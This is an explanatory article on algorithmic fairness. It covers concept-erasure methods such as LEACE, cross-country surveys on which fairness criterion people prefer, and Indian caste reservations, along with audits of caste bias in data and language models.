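A hospital can't detect a problem with LEACE by training a linear model to find tubes in the same data it used to calculate the edit, because LEACE guarantees that the model scores exactly 0.5 on that data. Comparing an attacker's score with the score from the diagnosis alone can also mislead. After LEACE, the attacker scored 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, but an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 among patients who shared it.

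The second check misses this because about 80% of the pairs in the overall score are images with different diagnoses. LEACE disrupts those comparisons, which lowers the overall score even if the attacker does well within each diagnosis. The same check would wrongly rate the within-diagnosis version as leakier than LEACE.

LEACE reduced performance most for collapsed lungs with a tube, as expected from the example with averages. Before the edit, a linear model ranked an image of a collapsed lung with a tube above an image with neither condition 95% of the time, compared with 61% afterward. For collapsed lungs without a tube, the rate fell from 89% to 81%.

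Removing the attribute within each diagnosis, rather than overall, avoided about three-quarters of the linear model's performance loss and left almost the same conditional leakage. This advantage matters less to a recipient who trains a neural network, because the network lost little performance under either edit. Neither edit would stop an attacker who trains a neural network from recovering the attribute.

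Some of the leakage arose because the researchers applied the edits to new patients. When they calculated LEACE on the same representations that would be released, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.56 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.53 among those with one, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 for the within-diagnosis version. The proof shows that the small amount of leakage left after LEACE is unavoidable.

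An edit can also increase leakage, as in the example. Weber and colleagues proposed protecting chest X-ray representations by subtracting the part that a regression on the protected attribute predicts. For a tube, this shifts all tube images by the overall difference in averages. He and colleagues found that this subtraction raised a neural network's score among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944.

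### Face photographs and the study's limits

He and colleagues used the CelebA photographs to vary how strongly the task and attribute were linked. They tested 85 pairs of characteristics, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four foundation models. After LEACE, a linear attacker scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces, but a neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. Among faces with the same task label, attackers kept more than 90% of their original advantage over guessing.

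The within-label version helped mainly when the two characteristics were strongly linked. Among the third of pairs with the strongest links, it avoided about two-thirds of the loss that came from comparing people who differed in the hidden attribute. Among the third with the weakest links, it did slightly worse than LEACE. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

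The base rates and the model's performance within each group also predicted that loss fairly well before anything was erased. The average error was about 0.003, compared with average losses of 0.011 to 0.014. On the X-rays, the predicted loss was 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128. A hospital could therefore estimate the loss to its linear users before deciding whether to apply LEACE.

The medical evidence is limited. The 19,237 images cover one hospital and one attribute, and only 170 show a tube without a collapsed lung. Each round had about 100 of these for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. The researchers had also explored the same X-rays before they fixed their hypotheses. With two other foundation models, the within-diagnosis version leaked slightly more than LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023. Both differences were within the 0.0785 margin that the researchers had set from the noise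 in their attack.

The study covers only yes-or-no labels and linear erasers. A hospital worried about attackers who use neural networks would need either a nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis, which He and colleagues do not provide, or controls such as restricted access and data-use agreements.

### Erasing more than averages

To stop a neural network from recovering the attribute, an eraser has to make the representation fully independent of it, so that both groups have the same distribution of representations. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can do this in general without destroying other information, because a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. On standard tests, recent erasers still reduce attackers' accuracy to near chance, but they differ in how much other information they destroy.

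In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) use density matching. Their program looks for a set of directions in which the two groups have nearly the same distribution and discards the others. The engineer chooses how many directions to keep.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead train a series of small encoders. Each encoder reduces a measure of dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships, and is trained to preserve useful information. In their tests, attackers scored 8 to 14 points above guessing against the best earlier methods, but no better than guessing against Obliviator.

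*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) adds a decoder that has to reconstruct the original representation from the edited one plus the attribute, such as gender. Because the decoder is given the person's gender, the encoder can drop it without making the reconstruction worse, but the reconstruction objective pushes the encoder to keep everything else.

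The table compares the methods on BERT representations of biographies. The first two rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the rest are approximate figures from Simai and colleagues.

| | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 of 768 directions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
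| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Autoencoder, without profession labels | 56% | 74% |

The autoencoder's lead is large, but its designers ran the comparison, and each paper trained its own attackers. The ranking can also change with the data. Using density matching to remove race from tweets lowered attackers' accuracy at predicting race from 88.0% to 57.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older methods did better on both measures, with attackers' accuracy at 53.7% and sentiment accuracy at 73.9%.

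How much accuracy is lost also depends on the model that produced the representations. Obliviator erased gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession labels when the representations came from DeepSeek, a much larger language model than BERT. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. This is only partly right, because no choice of model can remove a real difference in base rates. They also found that erasure reduced accuracy more when one group wrote most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones. They attribute this to the biased sample, but sentiment itself predicts race in such data, so requiring independence from race would reduce accuracy even with a perfect estimate.

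Hiding gender did not fully equalize error rates either. When density matching kept only 50 directions, attackers identified gender correctly 54.1% of the time, compared with 53.5% for guessing. The typical gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 15.6 points but was still 8.2, and accuracy in predicting profession had fallen to 54.1%.

The autoencoder can provably erase the attribute and keep all other information if that information is independent of the attribute. Biographies don't meet this condition, because the share of women differs between professions. Simai and colleagues report that small violations do little harm in simulations, but they caution that erasure does not guarantee fairness. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) worked out how much information can survive perfect erasure. Their erasure method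 requires knowing the distribution of the representations, which is hard to estimate from a small sample.

All these methods aim at overall independence, so even a better one would conflict with separation. If base rates differ, a useful representation would keep some conditional leakage. Such leakage can also occur when base rates are equal. In the earlier tweet example, a yes-or-no mark revealed something about the group only when combined with the sentiment.

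### What a useful representation has to reveal

A hospital might want a representation that reveals only the diagnosis. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) examine this goal in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, naming it after the computer security rule that each program should have only the access it needs. They observe that a representation must reveal at least what the task label reveals. Anyone who can use it to diagnose a patient accurately can also use the diagnosis to guess whether the patient has a chest tube.

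Their theorem assumes that the label is never certain, so any diagnosis could be correct for any image. Under this assumption, a representation that improves guesses about the label by some factor must also improve guesses about some other attribute by at least about the same factor, even for someone who already knows the label. For example, if the representation raises accuracy on a diagnosis from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, an attacker who knows the diagnosis can use the representation to guess some other attribute about 1.6 times as accurately as with the diagnosis alone.

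Because of this uncertainty, a prediction differs from the label and can reveal more about the image. For example, if a model gives a high score to an image whose true label is "no collapsed lung", the score shows that the image looks like a collapsed lung. If the label were a fixed function of the image, the hospital could release the label itself and reveal nothing beyond it.

The theorem doesn't identify the attribute, which could be an obscure and harmless feature of the image. A hospital may therefore still be able to hide everything about a specific attribute, such as race, except what the diagnosis reveals about it. But unless the diagnosis is certain from the image, the hospital can't promise that a useful representation reveals only the diagnosis.

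Stadler and colleagues tested this on face photographs, using each of 12 characteristics in turn as the task. For every task, the representation helped an attacker infer at least one other characteristic more than it helped with the task. For example, a model trained to recognize smiling made it easier to guess whether annotators had labeled the person white. The researchers then used gradient reversal to hide the characteristic that leaked most. Its leakage fell, but each time an attacker could find another characteristic that leaked more than the task gained. The researchers call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

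## A four-country survey: which criterion people choose

The theorems show which criteria conflict, but not which one to give up. One way to decide is to ask the public, and most researchers who have done so have asked Americans. Of the 39 studies that *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviews, 23 took place in the United States and only one in China alone. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) asked the same questions of 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States.

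### Three scenarios and four rules

In each scenario, someone has to choose people from two groups without knowing for certain who is qualified.

- **Hiring.** A sales company has far more male applicants than female ones, and its male recruits have sold more on average. Qualified applicants are those who will have high sales after a year.
- **Art project.** A teacher wants to reward students who made excellent work entirely by themselves. Students whose parents are artists may have had help, which is hard to detect.
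- **Employee award.** A manager gives awards at mid-year and wants them to go to people with high sales at the end of the year. Most employees are men, but women have sold more in the past.

Sasaki and colleagues left out race, partly because the majority and minority groups differ from country to country.

They also replaced the criteria's technical names with plainer ones. To see how the rules differ, suppose 300 men and 100 women apply for 40 jobs, and 90 of the men and 10 of the women would sell well.

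| Criterion | Name in the survey | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | Equal number | 20 | 20 |
| Demographic parity | Equal ratio | 30 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal probability for qualified candidates | 36 | 4 |
| Equalized odds | Equal probability for qualified/unqualified candidates | 36 | 4 |

The last two rows assume that the recruiter hires only people who would sell well. Both rules then allow the company to hire 40% of the good sellers of each sex. They differ only when the recruiter hires some poor sellers, because equalized odds also requires poor sellers of each sex to have the same chance of being hired.

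Respondents read an explanation of each rule and answered two quiz questions about it. For each scenario, they rated their agreement with every rule on a seven-point scale, then chose one of the rules or "a different rule". The list included no version of sufficiency, so the survey can't show whether people would side with ProPublica or Northpointe in the COMPAS dispute.

### What each country preferred

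The latest version of the paper, from May 2025, analyzes only the 1,532 people whose quiz answers indicated that they understood the criteria. French respondents favored equal numbers. Japanese and American respondents most often chose equal opportunity. Chinese respondents' top choice depended on the scenario, though equalized odds was their most popular choice overall.

Sasaki and colleagues expected China and Japan to resemble each other, and France to resemble the United States. Instead, Japan was closer to the United States, and France differed from both. They conclude that no single criterion will suit every country, but four countries are too few to generalize about Asia or the West.

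They suggest that the French choice reflects affirmative action to balance genders and races in employment. This explanation fits gender better than race, since French law prevented them from asking respondents about ethnicity. Equal numbers is also the easiest rule to understand. The French gave all four rules similar agreement scores, so their preference may not be strong.

An engineer couldn't satisfy that preference with any of the usual adversaries. In the hiring example, hiring equal numbers of women and men means hiring 20% of the women and 7% of the men. An adversary for demographic parity would push those rates together, and one for equalized odds would push toward the last row of the table.

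Many Japanese respondents chose "a different rule" for the art project because they thought a student's parents should not matter. In effect, they wanted the teacher to ignore the attribute. But in this scenario, parents' help is part of what makes a student unqualified, so a teacher who judged only the finished work would reward the students who had been helped.

### Differences within countries

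Country had a larger effect on which criterion people chose than any personal trait in the survey did. Within each country, followers of the main religion answered much like people with no religion, while people of the same religion in different countries often disagreed. Members of the same ethnic group also chose differently in different countries.

Gender made no significant difference in most scenarios, although men leaned slightly toward demographic parity. An early version of the paper suggested that people may choose the criterion that benefits them. This could explain men's answers about the employee award, where women had sold more and equal opportunity would favor women. It doesn't explain their answers about hiring, because in the example men get 36 jobs under equal opportunity and only 30 under demographic parity.

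Age and education are harder to separate from country. When Sasaki and colleagues pooled all four countries, education was highly significantly associated with the choice in every scenario, and people who had not finished high school tended to prefer equal numbers in hiring. Within single countries, the associations for the art project and the employee award were weaker or absent. Smaller samples explain some of this. Another likely reason is that the Chinese sample had far more university graduates than China's population does, so comparing graduates with everyone else partly compares China with the other countries. Age also showed clear differences in the pooled hiring answers but few within countries. Young Chinese respondents often chose equalized odds for the art project but equal opportunity for the employee award.

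Most respondents also chose different rules for different scenarios. The share who chose the same rule in all three ranged from 30% in the United States to 40% in Japan, while 15% to 19% chose a different one each time. If everyone had picked at random from the five options, 4% would have chosen the same rule throughout and 48% a different one each time, so people do have some stable preferences. Answers on hiring and on the employee award were not noticeably more alike than answers on other pairs of scenarios, even though both concern sales jobs and gender.

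### Loans, bail and job coaching

Results also vary among studies within one country. According to the survey's review of earlier work, people preferred demographic parity for predictions of crime and skin cancer, and equalized odds for child welfare. Harrison and colleagues found that a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates for bail decisions. Sengewald and colleagues found that people considered equal opportunity and equalized odds fairer than demographic parity in recruitment. The scenario may explain some of these differences, but the researchers also offered different options and asked in different ways.

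People gave a different answer again when the question was about loans. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked 200 Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with known repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates. For rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional division is about $31,800 and $18,200.

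Respondents rated the proportional division fairer than the equal one at every pair of rates. They also rated it fairer than giving one applicant everything when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but not when the rates were much further apart.

Saxena and colleagues call the proportional division "calibrated fairness", a term that here describes how to share money between two individuals. Northpointe's defenders used "calibration" for a different property, that a score means the same thing in two groups. The result is therefore not evidence that the public prefers sufficiency. A recruiter also couldn't apply the rule directly, because a job can't be divided in the ratio 70 to 40.

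In a second study, 1,800 other Americans also learned each applicant's race. The proportional division remained the favorite overall. When the applicants' rates were 70% and 40%, participants rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only when the better applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues interpreted this as support for affirmative action.

Guidance can change which criterion people choose, even when the facts stay the same. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) showed 109 science and engineering students in Zurich how a model had assigned Black and white job seekers to a coaching program. About half then chose directly from four measures to compare between the groups. The others first decided who benefits from the program, then whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find work after coaching. These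 two answers determined their measure. The counts below are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Measure to compare between groups | Chosen directly | Chosen with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Selection rate (demographic parity) | 14 | 8 |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 17 | 31 |
| Share who received coaching and found a job | 4 | 10 |

Kandul and colleagues emphasize the increase in the last row, from 4 students to 10, but it could be chance. The larger change was toward equal opportunity, and the design may have caused it. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to that measure, so students who answered at random would have reached it half the time, or about 27 times out of 55.

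Kandul and colleagues conclude that such preferences are malleable and warn that someone could exploit this. They also found that the size of the gap affected the students' fairness judgments more than the choice of measure did. The students calculated the gap on the measure they had chosen and, whichever it was, judged the assignments less fair when the gap was larger. A company that wants its model to look fair could therefore steer people toward the measure with the smallest gap.

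### Is inequality caused by luck fair?

Some of the disagreement over criteria may come from disagreement about whether people should bear the effects of luck. Suppose men in the hiring scenario sell more because they had better training as teenagers. Someone who thinks people should not lose out through bad luck has a reason to want equal selection rates despite the difference in sales, while someone who accepts the effects of luck has less reason to object if the company hires the people who will sell the most.

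Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, studied attitudes to luck in an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The experiment did not ask about algorithms and involved no protected groups or predictions, so it can only suggest why people might prefer one criterion to another. The fieldwork took place in 2018, and according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026.

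Each participant decided how to split $6 between two real workers who had done the same online job. One worker was due to receive all of it, and the participant could leave this unchanged or move some of the money to the other. Some participants learned that a lottery had decided who would get the $6, and others learned that the money had been assigned to the more productive worker. A third group was also told about a lottery, but half of any money they moved would be lost.

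The researchers scored the inequality that participants left between two workers from 0, when both got the same, to 1, when one got everything. In draft results that Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) presented under the same title, average inequality rose by 0.26 when workers were rewarded for productivity instead of luck, but by only 0.05 when redistribution was made costly.

The researchers distinguish three views. Egalitarians reject inequality whether it comes from performance or luck, meritocrats accept it only when it comes from performance, and libertarians accept it in both cases. Each participant saw only one version of the experiment, so the researchers estimate the share of each view in a country instead of classifying individuals. For example, if 80% of a country's participants accept inequality based on performance and 30% accept inequality based on luck, the estimate is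 30% libertarians, 50% meritocrats and 20% egalitarians. This assumes that anyone who accepts inequality based on luck would also accept it based on performance.

People in different countries disagreed mainly about inequality caused by luck. The draft results rank 60 countries from the least accepting of inequality to the most. When performance decided pay, the United States ranked 57th and China 58th. When a lottery decided it, France ranked 9th, Japan 25th, the United States 28th and China last.

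These rankings loosely resemble the results of the four-country survey. The French accepted the least inequality from luck and preferred equal numbers, while Japan and the United States were close together in both studies. But with only four countries, the resemblance could easily be a coincidence. China also fits poorly, since accepting inequality from luck gives people no obvious reason to prefer equalized odds, the survey's most demanding rule on errors.

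The Chinese result is also uncertain. Urban (2025), in *Inequality acceptance in China*, describes another study in which people in China, like Americans, considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. People's stated views on inequality in general may differ from how they divide $6. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers behind the 60-country experiment, suggests instead that some cultures may not recognize luck in the same sense because they believe everything happens for a reason.

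National averages also hide disagreement within countries. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country. The United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats. The main difference is that the United States has more libertarians and Norway has more egalitarians.

Two meritocrats can also disagree about which criterion to use. One who believes that high sales reflect effort has a reason to choose equal opportunity, while one who believes that they reflect a fortunate upbringing has a reason to choose demographic parity. Asking them why they chose a criterion would reveal more than counting their choices.

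### Should the most popular criterion win?

There is a reasonable case for giving the public a say in choosing between criteria, because the choice depends on values, and an engineer's training gives no special authority over those. People also have to live with the decisions, and they may reject a system they consider unfair. Saxena and colleagues argue more modestly that public attitudes are one useful input to a discussion between engineers and ethicists.

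It is unclear how many people in the four-country survey understood the question. Sasaki and colleagues excluded 62% of respondents because of their quiz answers. Keeping them would have mixed real preferences with guesses, but the remaining 38% may not represent the public. The exclusion probably affected the results, because people with low, middle and high quiz scores made significantly different choices in every country and every scenario.

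The questionnaire may have caused some of the confusion. In the English text printed with the paper, the definition of "equal ratio" repeats the definition of "equal number", though the example beneath it is correct. If American respondents saw the same text, anyone who relied on the definition would have got a quiz question wrong. The wording for equalized odds in the art project may also have put people off, because it describes deliberately selecting some students whose work did not deserve an award.

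The questionnaire also did not mention the drawbacks of each rule. It did not tell respondents, for example, that equalizing error rates in the census experiment left the "high income" label wrong for about half of the women who received it. People who accept a rule may change their minds when they see a result like that.

Counting first choices is a poor way to measure support, even among people who understood everything. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are similar, so they can split the vote. If 35% of people chose equal numbers, 30% chose equal opportunity and 25% chose equalized odds, equal numbers would win although 55% wanted a rule based on qualifications. Letting people rank the rules, or using the agreement scores, would avoid this problem.

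Even an accurate count would show only what people think is fair, and a majority can be wrong. If most people in a country accept inequality caused by luck, someone born into a disadvantaged group there has the same complaint as a similar person in Norway. Defenders of majority choice can reply that people will always disagree about justice, so a society needs a legitimate way to settle those disagreements. They can add that an engineer who overrules the public is not obviously more legitimate. This is a good argument for letting the public choose between reasonable criteria, but it is much weaker when one group would be choosing how many errors another group has to bear.

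Protected attributes matter largely because majorities have often treated minorities badly, and most respondents in a representative survey belong to the majority. In the second loan study, 74% of participants were white and 9% were Black, so its averages mostly reflect what white Americans consider fair to Black applicants. The Zurich students judged how Black job seekers were treated in another country. Sasaki and colleagues had too few Black and Hispanic respondents in China and Japan to analyze their answers. They also doubt that the majority's choice is necessarily the best one.

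Researchers could at least recruit more people from the affected groups and report their answers separately. Before consulting anyone, a designer could also set limits, such as a minimum true positive rate for every group and a maximum false positive rate. The public would then choose only among models that meet them. The limits would themselves be a disputable judgment about fairness, but a minority that lost the vote could still appeal to them.

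## India: caste, reservations and missing labels

The four-country survey did not include India, whose constitution already provides for quotas that divide places between groups. The quotas are mainly a response to caste, a social rank that people inherit and usually marry within. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) puts the population at 17% Dalits (whom other castes long treated as "untouchable"), 8% Adivasis (Indigenous peoples) and 40% Other Backward Classes (a broad category of other disadvantaged castes).

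"Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond" examines whether fairness methods developed in the West would work in India. It draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, 24 of them based in India, and on news reports and policy documents about Indian systems. All 36 had spent at least ten years working with marginalized communities or on social justice.

### What the interviews found

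Fairness statistics depend on each record describing one person, but Indian records often don't. Women often borrow phones, so an app that identifies people by phone number mixes up its users. In household surveys, men sometimes answer for women. Some women took out loans in the names of male relatives to avoid bias in credit scoring, and then repaid them. A model trained on those loans would attribute the women's repayments to men, and equalizing error rates between the recorded sexes wouldn't fix that. Other people were missing from the data because half the population had no internet access at the time.

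Proxies also work differently in India. Many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, so a postcode is less informative about a resident than an American ZIP code is. One interviewee pointed out that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

The interviewees also described weak institutions. ProPublica could investigate COMPAS because Florida released the scores, but Indian data on jobs, education and imprisonment by group were often not public. Journalists rarely investigated algorithms, and people harmed by a system had little chance of redress. Sambasivan and colleagues therefore warn that making only a model's outputs fair can be "window dressing".

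The researchers chose interviewees who knew these problems well, so the study is better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are. The theorems about conflicting criteria still apply in India, but engineers can use them only with accurate records of groups and outcomes.

### Reservations compared with independence and separation

Sambasivan and colleagues trace equal opportunity and equalized odds to American law and philosophy. Nearly all their interviewees suggested reservations as an Indian alternative. These are quotas for disadvantaged groups in education and public employment. The state of Karnataka long reserved 15% of places for Scheduled Castes (the legal category for Dalits), 3% for Scheduled Tribes (Adivasis) and 32% for Other Backward Classes. Everyone could compete for the remaining half.

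Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 posts, and 900 of them belong to groups with reservations. The other 100 had better schooling, so 60 of them would do the job well, compared with 300 of the 900. Suppose also that the employer can identify the 360 who would do the job well and hires only from among them. Each cell in the last two columns gives the figure for the groups with reservations first.

| Rule | Posts for groups with reservations | Posts for others | Selection rates | Share of capable applicants hired |
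|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half reserved, others win every open post | 50 | 50 | 6%, 50% | 17%, 83% |
| Independence | 90 | 10 | 10%, 10% | 30%, 17% |
| Separation | 83 | 17 | 9%, 17% | 28%, 28% |

A reservation guarantees a minimum number of places, so it satisfies independence only if each group's share of the places matches its share of the applicants. Like independence, it doesn't rely on recorded outcomes, which caste prejudice may have affected.

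Reservations also use the protected attribute openly, whereas adversarial debiasing is meant to hide it. An employer fills the posts reserved for a category by ranking the applicants within it. Debiasing that only shifted a whole group's scores, for example by adding ten points to each, would therefore not change who gets the reserved half of the posts, although it could change who gets the open ones.

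University admissions are more complicated because a joint process assigns students to hundreds of programs using test scores, the students' ranked preferences and several quotas. Economists study this as matching under distributional constraints, but Sambasivan and colleagues noted that fairness researchers had paid it little attention.

### Arguments over the quotas

Supporters see reservations as repair for centuries of subordination, and Sambasivan and colleagues cite several studies in which the policy moved resources to oppressed groups. Critics worry about equality of opportunity for everyone else. In 1992 the Supreme Court capped reservations at 50% to balance the two concerns.

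A 2022 Karnataka law raised the state's total reservations to 56%, above the ceiling. According to The News Minute's *Karnataka HC strikes down 56% reservation*, the state argued that more than 90% of its people belonged to the eligible groups and that reservations should reflect their share of the population. This argument resembles the independence criterion, except that it counts residents instead of applicants. The state's High Court rejected the argument in October 2026 and struck down the increase.

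The challengers included engineering graduates who had applied for city jobs and, according to The Pioneer's *Karnataka High Court strikes down enhanced SC, ST quota, cites 50% ceiling* (2026), the state president of a Scheduled Castes federation. Karnataka's deputy chief minister responded that the ruling had far-reaching implications for social justice. The ceiling limits only the places guaranteed to eligible groups, whose members can also win open posts. If they rarely do, the tenth of the population that isn't eligible could end up with nearly half the places.

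People also disagree about who within a group should benefit. The rules for Other Backward Classes exclude a better-off "creamy layer". Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court reserves order on Centre’s plea to defer OBC creamy layer* (2026) reports that the national government asked for two years to implement a ruling on how to define this layer. A separate petition seeks income-based quotas inside all the reserved categories. LiveLaw's *'Reservation Not Only Based On Economic Status'* (2026) reports that the government opposes it, arguing that reservations rest on historical factors and social backwardness. The petitioners have a strong case if the purpose is to reduce poverty, but a prosperous Dalit may still need reservations if the purpose is to end exclusion by caste.

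### Missing labels and guesses from surnames

To remove caste from a model, an adversary needs training examples labeled with caste. Applicants for reserved places declare their category, but a lender or hospital usually has no such record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds no performance data broken down by caste for any system in use in India. It also warns that caste data collected for an audit could be misused. An employer, for example, could use it to discriminate.

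Engineers can try to guess caste from names instead. *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (2022) describes classifiers trained to do this on examination records and electoral rolls. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) tested general-purpose language models on the task without special training. The best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, correctly classified 75.3% of names in land records from Bihar into four reservation categories, but only 57.7% of names of village council heads in Rajasthan, which less often indicate caste. On the easier task of telling Scheduled Castes from Scheduled Tribes among 131 legislators elected to reserved seats, it was right 99.2% of the time.

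Surnames are much less useful for identifying caste in some regions and communities. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) uses them only for Hindus in eleven northern states, because many southern Indians take a father's name or a village name instead. It also leaves out politicians with names such as Kumar and Singh, which many castes share. Even when a surname doesn't indicate caste, an employer may still learn it, since *Making the Elite* (2022) suggests that personal interviews reveal caste through details of a candidate's background.

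Wrong guesses about caste can hide unfairness. Suppose two castes are equally large and caste is guessed correctly for 75% of the people in each. Each guessed group is then three-quarters one caste and one-quarter the other. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the decisions, a real gap of 20 points in selection rates will appear to be only 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = 10 points.

The problem is worse when the errors are related to the decisions. Suppose a lender approves 24 of 60 Dalit applicants with recognizable surnames, 8 of 40 Dalit applicants with neutral surnames, and 48 of 100 applicants from other castes. An auditor who guesses caste from surnames will find approval rates of 40% in both groups (24 of 60 and 56 of 140). The true rates are 32% for Dalits and 48% for everyone else, but an adversary trained on the same guesses would have no gap to correct.

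### Caste and sex together

Correct labels for each attribute may still not be enough. Suppose a training program selects people at these rates:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalits (100 women, 100 men) | 15% | 45% | 30% |
| Others (300 women, 300 men) | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| All castes | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Selection can be independent of caste and of sex even when Dalit women are selected half as often as people in general. An adversary that sees only the decision can't predict either attribute better than chance in this case, so it misses the disparity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticizes audits that check one attribute at a time for the same reason.

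An adversary that predicts the combination of caste and sex would detect the problem, but it needs both labels for the same people. Adding religion would create 48 groups, from four reservation categories, six religions and two sexes. Many of these groups would contain too few people for the adversary to learn from or for an auditor to measure error rates reliably.

### Debiasing from people's own descriptions

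Some methods use other information about each person instead of labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the short self-descriptions that people write for their online profiles. These may mention a job, a hometown or a native language, and so hint at several attributes at once.

Their method, H-SAL, adapts an earlier concept-erasure technique called SAL. SAL finds the directions in a representation that vary most closely with a labeled attribute and deletes them. H-SAL replaces the label with a vector *h* that a language model computes from the profile. It averages the product *xh*ᵀ over all the examples, where *x* is the representation to be edited, and uses the resulting matrix to find the directions most strongly linked to the profiles. The main experiments delete 50 of these directions.

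This works only if the profile contains the right information. Shao and colleagues prove that if three quantities have no negative correlations with one another, and the middle one has correlations *a* and *b* with the other two, those two have a correlation of at least

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If a representation and an attribute each have a correlation of 0.9 with the profile, their correlation with each other is at least 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7, the lower bound is below zero, so a positive correlation between the representation and the attribute is no longer guaranteed. Deleting what the representation shares with the profile might then leave its information about the attribute in place.

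The researchers tested H-SAL on four Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, using it to predict whether readers had found an answer helpful. They compared error rates across groups defined by display name, gender, country, reputation and activity on the site. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three language models. The gap combines differences in error rates for helpful and unhelpful answers, so it measures separation.

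| Attribute and forum | Gap with no erasure | Gap with labels (SAL) | Gap with profiles (H-SAL) | Accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 points | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4%, 66.8%, 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 points | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0%, 60.9%, 57.1% |
| Country, English | 10.1 points | 9.8 | 9.4 | 59.3%, 59.5%, 57.8% |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 points | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8%, 59.1%, 58.1% |
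| Activity, English | 9.6 points | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6%, 62.2%, 61.7% |

H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of attribute and forum, tied in two and did worse in five. It was also less accurate in all 20. Part of its advantage comes from deleting more directions. When Shao and colleagues limited it to five, SAL left smaller gaps for reputation and activity on every forum. Some of the differences are also too small to trust. The gender test on Super User used only 376 answers, and the uncertainty in each gap was far larger than the improvement of about one point.

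The experiment included no caste data. To use the method, an Indian lender would need customers' written descriptions of themselves, and those descriptions would have to reflect caste. The lender would also need some caste labels to check whether the method had worked, though a small sample of volunteers might be enough. Shao and colleagues used labels for their evaluation, inferring gender from display names with a list of British baby names.

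Other label-free methods have similar limits. Shao and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Romanov and colleagues that uses vectors of people's names as stand-ins for race and gender. This method would work poorly for caste wherever surnames don't reliably indicate it.

### Caste bias in language models

Researchers can test a language model for caste bias without anyone's personal data, because they can write the caste into the prompt. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) hints at caste instead of naming it. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. On these questions, open-weight models averaged a bias score of 0.60 for caste, where zero means no bias. This was the highest average for any attribute tested. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. When the text did contain the answer, scores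 fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, so the models seem to use caste mainly when the answer is missing.

A low score can also mean that a model doesn't recognize the words. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five models on stereotypes from Goa. In English, they preferred the caste stereotype 53.5% to 67.3% of the time, where 50% means no preference. In Konkani, the local language, three models built for Indian languages scored 43.6% to 51.5%, perhaps because Konkani has its own names for castes.

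*AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 favored dominant castes such as Brahmins. Its method for intervening during text generation reduced caste bias in several other models and does not require users' caste labels.

Bias can also affect the advice people receive. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices in India's technology industry, changing one detail about the person at a time, such as caste, religion or disability. The recommended amounts differed by 20.2% on average, ranging from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for the Indian model Sarvam 105B. For most models, the largest gaps were between urban and rural users rather than between castes.

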